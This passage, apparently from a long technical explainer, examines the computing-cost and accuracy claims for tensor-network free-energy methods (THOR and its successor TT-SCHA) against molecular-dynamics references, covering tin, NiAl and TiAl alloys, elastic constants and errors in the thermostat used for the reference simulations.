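THOR would still save work on copper. With 100 points per scan, it needs about 200 energy calculations to compute a pressure (one scan at each of two volumes), compared with 20,000 MD steps. The same scans can be used at every temperature, so the saving grows with the number of temperatures. Argon at rank 2 needs about four times as many fibers, which cuts the saving at a single temperature from a factor of 100 to about 25. Based on these rough counts, there is no reason to expect the same speedup in all three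 tests.

### Where the 2,560 core-hours went

Calphy ran 82 calculations, covering two phases at 41 pressures, and each took about 31 core-hours. In the procedure Menon and colleagues describe, the switch to an Einstein crystal and the temperature sweep both run forward and back, and each of the four legs starts with its own equilibration. If every leg had 10,000 steps of equilibration and 50,000 of switching or sweeping, each calculation took 240,000 steps and the whole diagram about 20 million, at roughly half a core-second per step. If the runs were repeated, there were more steps and each step took less time, and the sample input file in Menon and colleagues' paper specifies three runs.

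The computing time for an MD step is roughly proportional to the number of atoms. Truong and colleagues do not state that number for tin, but half a core-second per step suggests thousands. THOR's scan moves one atom, and its computing time need not grow with the size of the crystal. Simulating twice as many tin atoms would therefore have doubled the speedup to about 1,000 without any change to THOR. A smaller cell might have been enough for tin. Menon and colleagues found that the finite-size error is inversely proportional to the number of atoms, so for their iron crystal about 300 atoms would keep it near 0.1 millielectronvolts per atom, although a small cell also needs longer runs to average out the noise.

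The total looks like a number of reserved cores multiplied by a whole number of hours, such as 128 cores for 20 hours. If so, it includes any time the cores sat idle. About three-quarters of the total probably went to pressures where white tin is stable at every temperature, so there is no boundary to find. THOR covered the same range, so this inflates the computing time for both methods without biasing the comparison.

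### Core-hours, waiting time and "seconds"

Core-hours measure computing work. The 82 calculations are independent, so they can run at the same time. On a single 64-core machine, 2,560 core-hours take 40 hours and 5 core-hours take less than five minutes, assuming both programs keep all the cores busy. The press release mentions "weeks of supercomputer time" for similar calculations, but the tin reference calculations would have taken less than two days on this one machine.

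The release also contrasts "seconds" with "thousands of hours". The seconds are consistent with a single integral, while the thousands of hours are for the whole diagram. If THOR covered all 41 pressures at the 21 temperatures from 100 to 600 K, for both phases, it treated 1,722 cases and spent about 10 core-seconds on each. Comparing the two figures directly would give a speedup of about 900,000, whereas the release gives 400. For one phase at one pressure, over the full range of temperatures, the comparable figures are 31 core-hours for the simulation and a little under 4 core-minutes for THOR.

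The scientific abstract has the same problem. Truong and colleagues list the tin diagram among results obtained "all within seconds of computation time", but the diagram took 5 core-hours, or 18,000 core-seconds.

### The simulation inside the THOR calculation

Truong and colleagues don't say whether the 5 core-hours include the MD runs that produced the starting structures, which could affect the comparison more than anything else. If each of the 82 structures needed a run of 10,000 steps, as long as one equilibration in the reference, with a cell of the same size, these runs alone would take about 107 core-hours. The speedup would then drop to 23-fold.

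The preparatory runs would fit into 5 core-hours only if they were shorter than 500 steps or used a much smaller cell. A smaller cell is quite plausible, because the scan only needs enough atoms to surround the one that moves. The published figure may well include the preparation, but a reader can't tell. The preparation also brings back some sampling noise, because any random error in the shape of the white tin cell affects THOR's free energy.

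The hardware is also unknown, and Truong and colleagues do not state that both calculations ran on the same machine. A new processor can do as much computation in one core-hour as an old one does in several. It is also unclear whether THOR's total includes the repeated calculations, with smaller and smaller steps in temperature and volume, that they used to check the results.

### A cheaper way to simulate the boundary

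Once one point on a phase boundary is known, the differences in entropy and volume between the phases give the boundary's slope there, so finding the boundary does not require a sweep at every pressure.

Cajahuaringa and Antonelli (2021), in *Non-equilibrium free-energy calculation of phase-boundaries using LAMMPS*, explain how to follow this slope during a simulation. They run both phases at once while the effective temperature changes. At each step, they adjust the pressure using the current differences in energy and volume, so that the two Gibbs free energies stay equal. A pair of runs traces the whole boundary.

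Cajahuaringa and Antonelli's example is close to the tin test because silicon also has a diamond structure and a white-tin structure. They traced the boundary between the two from 400 to 1,250 K in 100 picoseconds, with about 8,000 atoms in each phase. For silicon's melting line, they found that the results settled once a run lasted longer than about 50 picoseconds. Locating the first point took more work, with ten forward and ten backward runs for each free-energy calculation.

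Calphy offers the same technique. Menon and colleagues used it on titanium and found excellent agreement with separate sweeps at each pressure. For tin, finding a starting point would take two of the 82 calculations, or 62 core-hours. Tracing the boundary for 100 picoseconds in both phases, with 10 picoseconds of equilibration, would add about 29 core-hours. THOR would then be 18 times faster. But THOR could also skip most of its grid by repeatedly halving the temperature interval. This would find each crossing in about five steps instead of 21, raising its speedup again to about 76-fold.

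| Calculation of the tin boundary | Simulation (core-hours) | THOR (core-hours) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| As published | 2,560 | 5 | 512 |
| With 10,000 full-size MD steps added to THOR for each structure | 2,560 | 112 | 23 |
| With the simulation tracing the boundary | 91 | 5 | 18 |
| With the simulation tracing the boundary and THOR searching for each crossing | 91 | 1.2 | 76 |

Only the first row comes from a published timing. The others are estimates that assume 240,000 steps per Calphy calculation. Tracing the boundary in practice could be difficult where white tin is close to melting.

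Truong and colleagues compared THOR with Calphy, which needs far fewer steps than conventional thermodynamic integration. In a conventional integration, De Witte and colleagues ran 100,000 steps at each of ten values of λ, plus another 100,000 to correct for the change from fixed volume to fixed pressure. The total was 1.1 million steps for one phase at one temperature and pressure. Covering the tin grid this way would take about 1.9 billion steps, nearly a hundred times as many as Calphy's sweeps.

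### Speed at equal error

The random error of a simulation falls with the square root of its length, so a result ten times less precise takes about a hundredth of the computing time. THOR's computing time hardly depends on the error tolerance, because its rank-1 error is fixed. The speedup therefore depends on the error tolerance chosen for the comparison.

Truong and colleagues give no error bars for the Calphy boundary. If its free energies were precise to, say, 0.1 millielectronvolts per atom, the simulations were much longer than the comparison needed, because agreement on the 25 K grid tests THOR only to about 2 millielectronvolts. Simulations precise to 1 millielectronvolt could in principle take a hundredth of the computing time, which would make THOR only about five times faster. The reduction would be smaller in practice, because very fast sweeps dissipate so much energy that the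 forward and backward errors no longer cancel. If a precision of 0.1 millielectronvolts were required, THOR would be no use at any speed unless its errors for gray and white tin happened to match that closely.

A useful speed comparison would state the error of both methods. Alexandrov and Petsev did this in 2026, when they reported a 420- to 500-fold saving for one run of the successor method. Their ratio is close to the 2025 figure but does not confirm it, because the algorithm, materials and reference were all different.

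### Approximations that also avoid simulation

The published comparison is between a fast approximation and a method that is exact in the limit of long runs. The quasi-harmonic approximation (QHA) is a more natural comparison, because it also avoids sampling and *Universal Thermodynamic Interatomic Potentials for Crystalline Materials* (2026) also treats it as a low-fidelity approximation. QHA replaces the crystal with coupled springs, calculates their free energy F from an exact formula, and then finds the cell that minimizes F + PV.

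QHA can require very little computation. Moving one atom slightly and computing the forces on all the others gives a column of the stiffness matrix, and symmetry gives most of the rest. Gray tin needs one such calculation for each cell, and white tin needs two. Comparing the number of energy or force calculations also avoids the problem of missing hardware details. *Thermodynamics of complex crystals from a generalized mean-field bond model* (2026) explains that the computation needed to go beyond QHA by sampling depends on the number of force evaluations and how much computation each one takes.

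| Method, for white tin at one pressure | Approximate number of energy or force calculations | Temperatures covered |
|---|---|---|
| QHA | Tens | All |
| THOR at rank 1 | 400 for each starting structure | All, if the cell stays the same |
| Calphy temperature sweep | 240,000 | All |
| Conventional thermodynamic integration | 1,100,000 | One |

The QHA count assumes ten or twenty different cells, and the THOR count assumes 100 points per scan, two distinct directions and two volumes. Repeating the THOR scans for a new cell at each of 21 temperatures would raise the THOR count to 8,400. The table does not include the MD that prepared THOR's structures.

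QHA includes the coupling between springs that rank 1 omits, but it does poorly when the forces are far from spring-like. *Thermodynamics-Informed Machine Learning for Energy Materials Discovery* (2026) notes that QHA breaks down for strongly anharmonic and dynamically unstable crystals. Methods that fix this are much more demanding and not yet routinely used at large scale, even with machine-learned potentials.

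Anharmonicity matters in tin, so the tin test could have made a stronger case for THOR. If Calphy's boundary at zero pressure lies well below the 460 K that Ko and colleagues found with QHA, and THOR reproduces it to within 25 K, then rank 1 captures something important that QHA misses. A QHA curve on the same graph would have shown whether it does, and would have taken very little computing time.

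*Thermodynamics of complex crystals from a generalized mean-field bond model* describes another way to include anharmonicity without a full simulation for every state, by modeling the crystal as a lattice of anharmonic bonds. With machine-learned potentials for aluminum and copper, the method gave anharmonic free energies within a few millielectronvolts per atom of those from thermodynamic integration, up to the melting point. For copper, this is a harder test than THOR's because it checks the free energy itself and includes temperatures where the atoms move much farther from their sites.

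### Generative models

Boltzmann generators are neural networks that learn to produce arrangements of atoms with roughly the right probabilities. Many of them use a normalizing flow, an invertible map y = f(x) from a simple system with known potential energy U₀ and free energy F₀ to the real crystal. Because the map is invertible, the network can keep track of how much it stretches or squeezes space. Each arrangement gets a weight that corrects for the network's mistakes, and the average weight gives the free energy:

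$$w(\mathbf{x})=e^{-[U(\mathbf{y})-U_0(\mathbf{x})]/kT}\left|\det\frac{\partial \mathbf{y}}{\partial \mathbf{x}}\right|,\qquad F=F_0-kT\ln\langle w\rangle$$

*Scalable Boltzmann Generators for equilibrium sampling of large-scale materials* (2025) points out that older ways of estimating free-energy differences need a chain of intermediate systems, while a trained network does not. The review *Generative Models for Crystalline Materials* (2025) describes a flow that produced absolute free energies for Lennard-Jones crystals and cubic ice. *Boltzmann Generators for Condensed Matter via Riemannian Flow Matching* (2026) uses test systems that include cubic ice with 216 and 1,000 particles, and its comparison with an earlier type of flow covers training time.

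The main drawback of a Boltzmann generator is that it must be trained. THOR needs no training and can start on a new crystal given only a potential and a structure. But a Boltzmann generator weights its samples to correct for an imperfect network, so with enough samples its answer converges on the exact one. THOR's rank-1 result has no such correction, although the same formula could provide one. Drawing each coordinate independently from its own fiber and averaging the weights would recover the missing coupling. This might work for a small cell, but in a large crystal the weights would vary so much that a few samples would dominate the average.

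### The case for THOR

THOR is most useful when a potential is slow to evaluate, because it reduces the number of energy calculations. Truong and colleagues chose a MEAM formula for tin because the reference line required so many simulations. With a neural network, each of those 20 million steps would have taken longer, while THOR, which accepts any potential that returns an energy, would still have needed only its few scans.

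Simulations can also be shortened in this situation. Menon and colleagues first calculated the free energy of copper with a simple formula, then switched from that formula to a machine-learned potential about a hundred times slower. Because the two potentials are much more alike than copper and an Einstein crystal, the switch took 10 picoseconds of simulated time instead of 50, with no loss of precision. THOR's advantage in the number of calculations could still be much larger, but the only machine-learned potential in the 2025 tests was the argon network, for which rank 1 was not accurate enough.

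THOR also has the advantage of no sampling noise, so it gives the same answer every time for a given structure and grid. In the University of New Mexico release, Petsev describes tensor networks as a new standard of accuracy and efficiency for benchmarking other approaches. That is a reasonable ambition, but a benchmark's error must be known and smaller than that of the methods it checks. The rank-1 results are repeatable, but their error isn't known.

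Thermodynamic integration therefore remains the usual choice when accuracy matters. *Computing binary alloy phase diagrams with explicit configurational and vibrational entropy* (2026) still uses Calphy to calculate free energies, in an automated workflow whose only inputs are a potential, a list of candidate phases and the ranges of temperature and composition.

### "Without loss of accuracy"

In the release, this phrase can only mean that THOR agrees with MD for the same potential. That is a fair description of the copper results, as far as the published graph can show, but not of the argon results at rank 1. Tin is the only material with a timing. Because of the coarse grid used for tin, the measured speedup applies to a calculation whose accuracy is known only to about 2 millielectronvolts per atom in the difference between two free energies.

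## Nickel-aluminum and titanium-aluminum: where the first method fails and what replaced it

Truong and colleagues ended their 2025 paper hoping to extend the method beyond crystals of identical atoms. In November 2026 Alexandrov and Petsev tried it on two ordered alloys, in which each element has its own set of sites. In NiAl, every nickel atom sits at the center of a cube of eight aluminum atoms, and every aluminum atom at the center of a cube of eight nickel atoms. In γ-TiAl, layers of titanium and aluminum alternate in a slightly stretched face-centered cubic lattice. Because the 2025 method, direct TT-cross, gave unreliable pressures, Alexandrov and Petsev developed TT-SCHA to replace it. (SCHA stands for self-consistent harmonic approximation.)

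For both alloys they used embedded-atom potentials, which have the form

$$U=\tfrac12\sum_{i\neq j}\varphi(r_{ij})+\sum_i F_i(\rho_i),\qquad \rho_i=\sum_{j\neq i} f_j(r_{ij})$$

Here φ is the energy of a pair of atoms, ρ_i is the electron density at atom i from its neighbors, and F_i is the energy of placing the atom in that density. The copper potential in the 2025 test has the same form, with a negative square root as F. The TiAl potential comes from Zope and Mishin's *Interatomic potentials for atomistic simulations of the Ti-Al system* (2003).

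### Good energies and bad pressures

The rank-1 formula needs only a small change for an alloy, a separate length L for each element. For NiAl, where every site has cubic symmetry, it becomes

$$Z\approx e^{-U_0/kT}\,(L_{\text{Ni}}\,L_{\text{Al}})^{3N/2}$$

Between 100 and 800 K, rank 1 gave the energy to within 1 millielectronvolt per atom for NiAl and 3 millielectronvolts per atom for TiAl. Its pressure for TiAl was 1 to 2% too high. For NiAl, the pressure was 6 to 7% too low in ordinary x, y and z coordinates, and 14 to 16% too high in coordinates that follow the crystal's natural vibrations.

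These percentages come from a stricter test than the 2025 ones. Alexandrov and Petsev held each alloy at the volume it has at absolute zero and zero pressure, where the motionless lattice contributes almost no pressure, so nearly all of the pressure is thermal. At 300 K that is about 2 GPa for NiAl, close to the thermal pressure in the copper test. An error of 6 or 7% is only 0.12 to 0.14 GPa, which would be hard to see on the published copper graph. Rank 1 may therefore have been just as inaccurate for copper, so the alloy results don't prove that alloys are harder.

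As in the two-spring example, neglecting the coupling between springs leaves the energy right but can change the pressure. Alexandrov and Petsev calculated how much the coupling between the two elements matters if the crystal consists of perfect springs. Its configurational integral is then

$$Z=e^{-U_0/kT}\,Z_{\text{Ni}}\,Z_{\text{Al}}\,\det(1-M)^{-1/2}$$

where Z_Ni is the integral for the nickel atoms with the aluminum atoms held still, Z_Al is the reverse, and the matrix M describes the coupling between them. M does not depend on temperature, so it has no effect on the energy. But it adds 0.095 GPa to the pressure at 100 K, about 14% of the total. It also lowers the free energy by 2.9 millielectronvolts per atom at 100 K, and by three times as much at 300 K.

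In ordinary coordinates, rank 1 omits both this coupling and the coupling between atoms of the same element. If the atoms were joined by perfect springs, its free energy at 300 K would therefore have to be at least 8.6 millielectronvolts per atom too high, somewhat more than the 6 estimated earlier for copper. Since the pressure is only 6 to 7% too low, other errors must partly cancel the missing 14%.

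Using the natural vibrations as coordinates removes the coupling from harmonic (spring-like) forces, but anharmonic forces still couple nearly every vibration to every other. A 54-atom cell has 159 vibrations, which form 12,561 pairs. Each pair interacts weakly, but a rank-1 representation omits all of these interactions, and the rank needed to include them grows with the number of pairs.

The NiAl potential may cause part of the 14 to 16% error, because its pair function is a table with small irregularities at certain distances. Alexandrov and Petsev found that the thermal pressure per kelvin falls from 81 bar at low temperature to 67 bar at high temperature, and that smoothing the pair function over 0.03 ångströms removes 91% of this anomaly. Large thermal motions average over the irregularities, but a single vibration is spread over many atoms and moves each one only slightly. A calculation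 based on such small motions could overestimate the pressure by about a fifth, which is close to the observed error. If so, much of the error comes from the table rather than the alloy.

### What higher ranks did

To see whether a higher rank would help, Alexandrov and Petsev went back to searching for the pivots adaptively and tried ranks 1 to 6 on 54-atom NiAl at 300 K. The table gives their results in the coordinates of the natural vibrations, with the free-energy errors converted to millielectronvolts per atom. The condition number measures how strongly inverting the pivot matrix can amplify small errors.

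| Rank | Free-energy error (meV per atom) | Pressure error | Largest condition number | Core-seconds per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | -0.37 | +11.5% | 1 | 64 |
| 2 | -0.06 | +2.9% | 1,600 | 182 |
| 3 | -0.04 | +2.8% | 3,700 | 443 |
| 4 | -0.02 | +2.2% | 26,000 | 935 |
| 6 | -0.003 | +2.0% | 510,000 | 2,124 |

The free energy converges well, but the pressure, which depends on small differences in free energy between neighboring volumes, stays about 2% too high. At rank 1, the free-energy error is less than half a millielectronvolt per atom, but the pressure error implies that the free-energy error changes by about a third when the volume changes by only 0.8%.

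Reusing the same pivots at all three volumes kept the results fairly consistent but did not remove the bias. Alexandrov and Petsev then searched for new pivots at each volume, at rank 4. The pressure varied by 4 to 15% from one set of starting pivots to another, and its average was sometimes too high and sometimes too low. With five starting sets, they couldn't tell whether reusing the pivots had caused the original bias.

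In a check at 200 points, the tensor train typically differed from the true function by 82 to 100% of the function's size. A train that is wrong almost everywhere can still have nearly the right integral, but there is then little reason to trust how that integral changes with volume.

In ordinary coordinates the adaptive calculation diverged at every rank. Another attempt, with fixed pivots at typical thermal displacements, gave pressures from -3.9 to 7.6 GPa at ranks 2 to 8, while MD gave 1.96 GPa. Higher ranks also removed the speed advantage. A rank-6 run took 2,124 core-seconds, while 120 picoseconds of MD at 800 K on a cell of the same size took about 6 seconds.

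### A spring model fitted to the moving crystal

Like the quasi-harmonic approximation, TT-SCHA starts with coupled springs. SCHA, which dates from the 1950s, sets their stiffness by averaging the curvature of the energy over the region where the atoms move, rather than using the curvature at the lattice sites. That region depends on the stiffness, so the calculation repeats until the two agree.

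One coordinate is enough to show how this works. The following example is an illustration and does not come from the paper. Let the energy be

$$U=\tfrac{\kappa}{2}q^2+\tfrac{g}{24}q^4$$

The curvature at displacement q is κ + gq²/2. On a spring of stiffness φ, the average of q² is kT/φ, so the self-consistent stiffness satisfies

$$\varphi=\kappa+\frac{g\,kT}{2\varphi}$$

With κ = 1 and gkT = 0.2, a first guess of φ = 1 gives 1.1, which gives 1.0909, then 1.0917, and the result settles at 1.0916. In the crystal, φ becomes a matrix Φ that contains the stiffness between every pair of coordinates, and the condition becomes

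$$\Phi=\langle\nabla^2U\rangle_\Phi$$

where the brackets denote an average over the thermal motion of the springs Φ. In Alexandrov and Petsev's calculations, each repetition reduced the error more than tenfold.

The condition also makes physical sense as a best fit. For any choice of springs, the Gibbs-Bogoliubov inequality gives an upper limit on the true free energy:

$$F\le F_{\text{GB}}=F_\Phi+\langle U-U_\Phi\rangle_\Phi$$

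U_Φ is the springs' energy and F_Φ is their free energy. The self-consistent springs make this limit stationary, and normally as low as possible. For NiAl, they are stiffer than the springs at the lattice sites by an average of 1.1% at 100 K and 3.6% at 800 K.

### Corrections from the third and fourth derivatives

The best springs still leave a difference W = U - U_Φ between the real energy and the model. An exact formula accounts for it, and expanding the logarithm turns the formula into a series:

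$$F=F_\Phi-kT\ln\langle e^{-W/kT}\rangle_\Phi=F_\Phi+\langle W\rangle_\Phi-\frac{\langle W^2\rangle_\Phi-\langle W\rangle_\Phi^2}{2kT}+\dots$$

The first two terms of the series add up to F_GB. The largest correction after that comes from the averaged third derivatives of the energy:

$$F_b=-\frac{kT}{12}\sum_{k,l,m}X_{klm}^2$$

Here X_klm is the averaged third derivative with respect to three vibrations, in units of kT and with each displacement measured in thermal widths. This correction grows as the square of the temperature. Three more terms, which contain the fourth derivatives and further products of the third derivatives, grow as the temperature cubed. Alexandrov and Petsev stop the series after these terms.

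For the 128-atom NiAl cell at 800 K, thermodynamic integration gave a true free energy 299.5 ± 2.9 millielectronvolts per cell below F_GB. The third-derivative correction accounts for 268.0 and the next three terms together account for 25.1, leaving 6.3, or about 0.05 millielectronvolts per atom, unaccounted for. All three smaller terms are needed because they partly cancel. In TiAl at the same temperature, they are -23.9, +62.8 and -58.6 millielectronvolts per cell.

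Direct TT-cross has to represent the Boltzmann factor, in which all the weak couplings appear together in an exponent. TT-SCHA needs only averages of the energy and its derivatives, which are much simpler to calculate because the energy is a sum of local contributions.

### One atom and its neighbors

Earlier versions of SCHA usually estimated the averages by random sampling or from MD. Alexandrov and Petsev calculate them by splitting the embedding energy around the average density ρ̄:

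$$F(\rho)=F(\bar\rho)+F'(\bar\rho)(\rho-\bar\rho)+\tilde F(\rho-\bar\rho)$$

The density ρ is a sum over neighbors, so the energy term that is linear in ρ can be added to the pair energy. Each pair then needs only a three-dimensional integral over its two atoms' relative displacement. An ordinary grid with 24 points along each axis is enough, and NiAl has only 336 pairs.

The remainder F̃ depends on all the neighbors at once, so it is stored as a tensor train. For one atom in the 128-atom NiAl cell, the full table would have about 10²⁶⁹ entries, but a train of rank 6 needs only about 70,000 numbers. The rank is low because the remainder is a function of one sum, the density. For example, (a + b)² = a² + 2ab + b² separates a from b with only three products, however many coordinates contribute to a and b. Alexandrov and Petsev choose the coordinates so that the first five account for about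 97 to 98% of the variation in density.

TT-cross can search for its own pivots here because the algorithm weights the entries by how likely the corresponding displacements are. In a test without these weights, it estimated the average remainder at 0.68 millielectronvolts, but the true value was 0.09. With them, rank 3 was enough to give 0.088.

The tensor train thus computes a much smaller share of the result than in 2025. In NiAl at 300 K, the remainder accounts for about 0.5% of the stiffness and 0.7% of the pressure, and ordinary three-dimensional integration gives the rest. The remainder is still needed, because omitting it lowers the NiAl pressure by 66 to 120 megapascals (MPa; 1,000 MPa is 1 GPa) between 600 and 1,000 K.

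All atoms of the same element have identical surroundings, so one nickel atom and one aluminum atom represent the whole crystal. The program stores the stiffness between each of these atoms and its neighbors within five lattice spacings. A Fourier transform, which describes the crystal's motion as waves, then gives the thermal displacements. The spring calculation takes about 70 seconds on one core for 250 to 65,536 atoms, whereas an earlier version that stored the full matrix needed 1,183 seconds for 1,024 atoms. For the corrections, the program integrates over all possible waves instead of summing over the vibrations of a finite cell, so the result describes an infinite crystal.

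The result has some numerical scatter, although Alexandrov and Petsev describe it as free of sampling error. Changing the starting pivots typically changes the pressure by 2 to 4 MPa, and by up to 9 MPa. More sweeps or a higher rank did not clearly reduce this scatter, so they average three runs. The integrals over waves use a finite set of evenly spread points with random shifts, which leaves an error of about 0.2% in the third-derivative correction and 1 to 2% in some of the smaller terms.

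### The comparison with 65,536 atoms

For the main test, Alexandrov and Petsev simulated 65,536 atoms of each alloy at five temperatures from 600 to 1,000 K. They calculated the free energy at 600 K by thermodynamic integration from an Einstein crystal, with ten values of λ, and extended it to higher temperatures using the simulated energies. Before the comparison, they set limits of 0.15 millielectronvolts per atom for the free energy, 0.5 for the energy and 0.005k for the entropy. The table gives the largest difference across the five temperatures.

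| Quantity | NiAl | TiAl |
|---|---|---|
| Free energy (meV per atom) | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| Energy (meV per atom) | 0.23 | 0.14 |
| Entropy (k per atom) | 0.0012 | 0.0021 |
| Pressure (MPa) | 20 | 6 |

This is much stronger evidence than the 2025 graphs, because it checks the absolute free energy of each crystal and gives numerical differences. The pressure error for NiAl at 1,000 K is 0.8%, compared with 6 to 16% for direct TT-cross between 100 and 800 K.

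TT-SCHA's free energies are 0.11 to 0.13 millielectronvolts per atom below the MD values for both alloys at every temperature. This difference is small but systematic, and is about thirty times the statistical error of the MD reference at 600 K. Without the three terms that grow as T³, the difference would be only about 0.01 millielectronvolts per atom at 600 K, but more than 0.3 at 1,000 K. These terms correct the temperature dependence but leave a nearly constant offset, which Alexandrov and Petsev do not explain.

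The pressure difference in NiAl grows from 5 MPa at 600 K to 20 MPa at 1,000 K. Terms beyond T³ may be responsible. Including a rough estimate of the next terms reduces the difference to between 2 and 8 MPa, but Alexandrov and Petsev did not calculate those terms and consider the cause unsettled.

### What the cost ratios include

The MD calculations took 129 core-hours for NiAl and 114 for TiAl, including the run to find the volume, measuring the Einstein crystal's spring constants, the thermodynamic integration and the five runs at constant temperature. One TT-SCHA run over the same five temperatures, with three volumes at each, took about 18 core-minutes for NiAl and 14 for TiAl. The published accuracy comes from averaging three TT-SCHA runs, so it is fairer to quote it with the speedups that count the time for all three, which are 140 for NiAl and 165 for TiAl.

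| Calculation | MD (core-seconds) | TT-SCHA (core-seconds) | MD divided by TT-SCHA |
|---|---|---|---|
| NiAl, 65,536 atoms, one TT-SCHA run | 463,000 | 1,110 | 420 |
| TiAl, 65,536 atoms, one TT-SCHA run | 411,000 | 830 | 500 |
| NiAl, 65,536 atoms, three TT-SCHA runs | 463,000 | 3,300 | 140 |
| TiAl, 65,536 atoms, three TT-SCHA runs | 411,000 | 2,500 | 165 |
| NiAl, pressure at one temperature, 1,024 atoms | 98 to 130 | 174 to 260 | About 0.5 |
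| NiAl, free energy at one temperature, 128 atoms | About 1,800 | About 1,100 | Under 2 |

The last two rows show how much the speedup depends on the size of the simulated crystal. For the pressure of a 1,024-atom cell, MD was about twice as fast. For the free energy of the 128-atom cell, Alexandrov and Petsev state that their method has no speed advantage. (That row uses their earlier program, and the MD time is for an error of 3 millielectronvolts per cell.)

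The large reference was also much more precise than necessary for the comparison. Its free energy at 600 K has a statistical error of 0.004 millielectronvolts (meV) per atom, but TT-SCHA differs from it by more than 0.1 meV per atom. Reaching a statistical error of 0.1 meV per atom with MD would in principle take only about 1/600 of the sampling, so at equal accuracy the speedup would be far below 420.

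TT-SCHA could also be made faster. It is written in Python, while LAMMPS, the simulation code it is compared with, is heavily optimized. Reusing pivots from an earlier run roughly halved the time needed to compute the 128-atom pressure without the T³ terms.

### Thermal expansion and elastic constants

Repeating the calculation at more volumes gives the volume at which the pressure is zero, and therefore how much the crystal expands on heating. For TiAl, TT-SCHA gives a linear expansion relative to 400 K of 0.314% at 600 K, 0.662% at 800 K and 1.038% at 1,000 K. Zope and Mishin found 0.32%, 0.67% and 1.05% at the same temperatures, using Monte Carlo simulation with the same potential. Their quasi-harmonic value at 1,000 K was 1.18%, so correcting for anharmonicity noticeably changes the result.

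Alexandrov and Petsev also calculated the first elastic constants in this line of work. The 2025 tests covered only energy, pressure and a phase boundary. To obtain the constants, they deformed the crystal by 1% in various directions and calculated how sharply the free energy rose. C₁₁ describes resistance to stretching along one axis, C₁₂ the sideways stress that this stretching causes, and C₄₄ resistance to one kind of shear.

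| Elastic constant (GPa) | 0 K | 300 K | 600 K | 1,000 K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NiAl, C₁₁ | 190.7 | 188.5 | 180.3 | 172.4 |
| NiAl, C₁₂ | 142.9 | 134.9 | 126.5 | 115.5 |
| NiAl, C₄₄ | 121.5 | 111.3 | 100.8 | 88.8 |
| TiAl, C₁₁ | 196.0 | 170.6 | 144.1 | 115.1 |
| TiAl, C₁₂ | 107.0 | 93.8 | 79.4 | 64.5 |
| TiAl, C₄₄ | 92.1 | 80.8 | 69.0 | 56.3 |

TiAl softens much more than NiAl. Its C₁₁ falls by about a third between 300 and 1,000 K, while NiAl's falls by less than a tenth.

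The values at absolute zero come from deforming the motionless lattice and involve no tensor trains. For TiAl, all six constants agree with those Zope and Mishin published to within 1 GPa. This confirms that Alexandrov and Petsev used the right potential and deformed the crystal correctly, but it does not test the thermal part of the calculation. They check that part only internally, for example by obtaining the same bulk modulus in two ways. A few MD calculations of the elastic constants at 600 or 1,000 K would test it more directly.

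Stretching TiAl by 1% at 1,000 K raises the free energy by only about 0.6 millielectronvolts per atom, so a scatter of 0.01 millielectronvolts can change a calculated elastic constant by a few gigapascals. With three sets of starting pivots, the results at 1,000 K failed two of the accuracy rules that Alexandrov and Petsev had written in advance. They ran six more sets and used the average of all nine, which has a standard error of at most 1.7 gigapascals. A single run can still be off by about 5 gigapascals.

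### Errors in the reference simulations

In Alexandrov and Petsev's free energy tests on the 128-atom NiAl cell at 800 K, thermodynamic integration gave a result 15 millielectronvolts per cell higher with MD than with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which proposes new arrangements by following short simulated trajectories. The TT-SCHA value lay between the two, so it could not show which was wrong.

To find out, they replaced the alloy with a crystal of perfect springs, for which the exact answer is known. The MD result was 16.0 ± 2.4 millielectronvolts too high. The cause was an option in the Langevin thermostat, which keeps the temperature steady by applying friction and random kicks to the atoms. According to LAMMPS's *fix langevin*, this option sets the total random force to zero. It does this by subtracting the same force from every atom. Nickel atoms are more than twice as heavy as aluminum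 atoms and need different kicks to balance their friction, so the equal subtraction upsets that balance. Turning the option off reduced the error to 2.1 ± 2.4 millielectronvolts, and giving all atoms the same mass also removed it.

The Monte Carlo method had a different problem because every trajectory had the same length. Some vibrations completed almost a whole number of half-cycles in each trajectory and kept returning to nearly the same displacement or its mirror image, so the simulation sampled them poorly. On the spring crystal, this produced an error of -21.9 ± 6.5 millielectronvolts, which disappeared when the trajectory lengths varied at random. The fixed length caused no measurable error on the real alloy potential.

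With both corrections, the two simulation methods agreed to within 1.8 ± 3.8 millielectronvolts per cell. The TT-SCHA free energy was 3.3 ± 1.5 millielectronvolts per cell above their combined value, or about 0.03 millielectronvolts per atom.

The thermostat error is about 0.12 millielectronvolts per atom, the same size and direction as the unexplained offset in the 65,536-atom comparison, but it probably doesn't explain that offset. The option affects only the net force on the whole cell, so its effect per atom should become negligible in a crystal 512 times larger.

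### Limits of the new method

TT-SCHA describes vibrations around a single crystal structure at temperatures well below the melting point. Alexandrov and Petsev exclude melting, phase transitions and defects that strongly displace the surrounding atoms from its scope. The test crystals had no missing or swapped atoms. The calculations treat the atoms as classical particles, as the 2025 tests did.

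The series of corrections has no proven range of validity. As a practical check, Alexandrov and Petsev calculate the ratio of the T³ terms to the larger third-derivative term. Between 600 and 1,000 K, this ratio rises from 0.08 to 0.13 for NiAl and from 0.06 to 0.09 for TiAl. They make no claim for cases where the ratio is not small. White tin could be such a case, since Šesták and colleagues found that its forces differ greatly from those of perfect springs.

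TT-SCHA has worked for two embedded-atom potentials, and the argument for a low rank depends on their form. The copper potential from 2025 has the same form, so TT-SCHA could probably repeat that test. The neural network for argon and the MEAM potential for tin have different forms, so TT-SCHA would need a new way to calculate the averages for either. Alexandrov and Petsev did not rerun any of the three 2025 tests with TT-SCHA.
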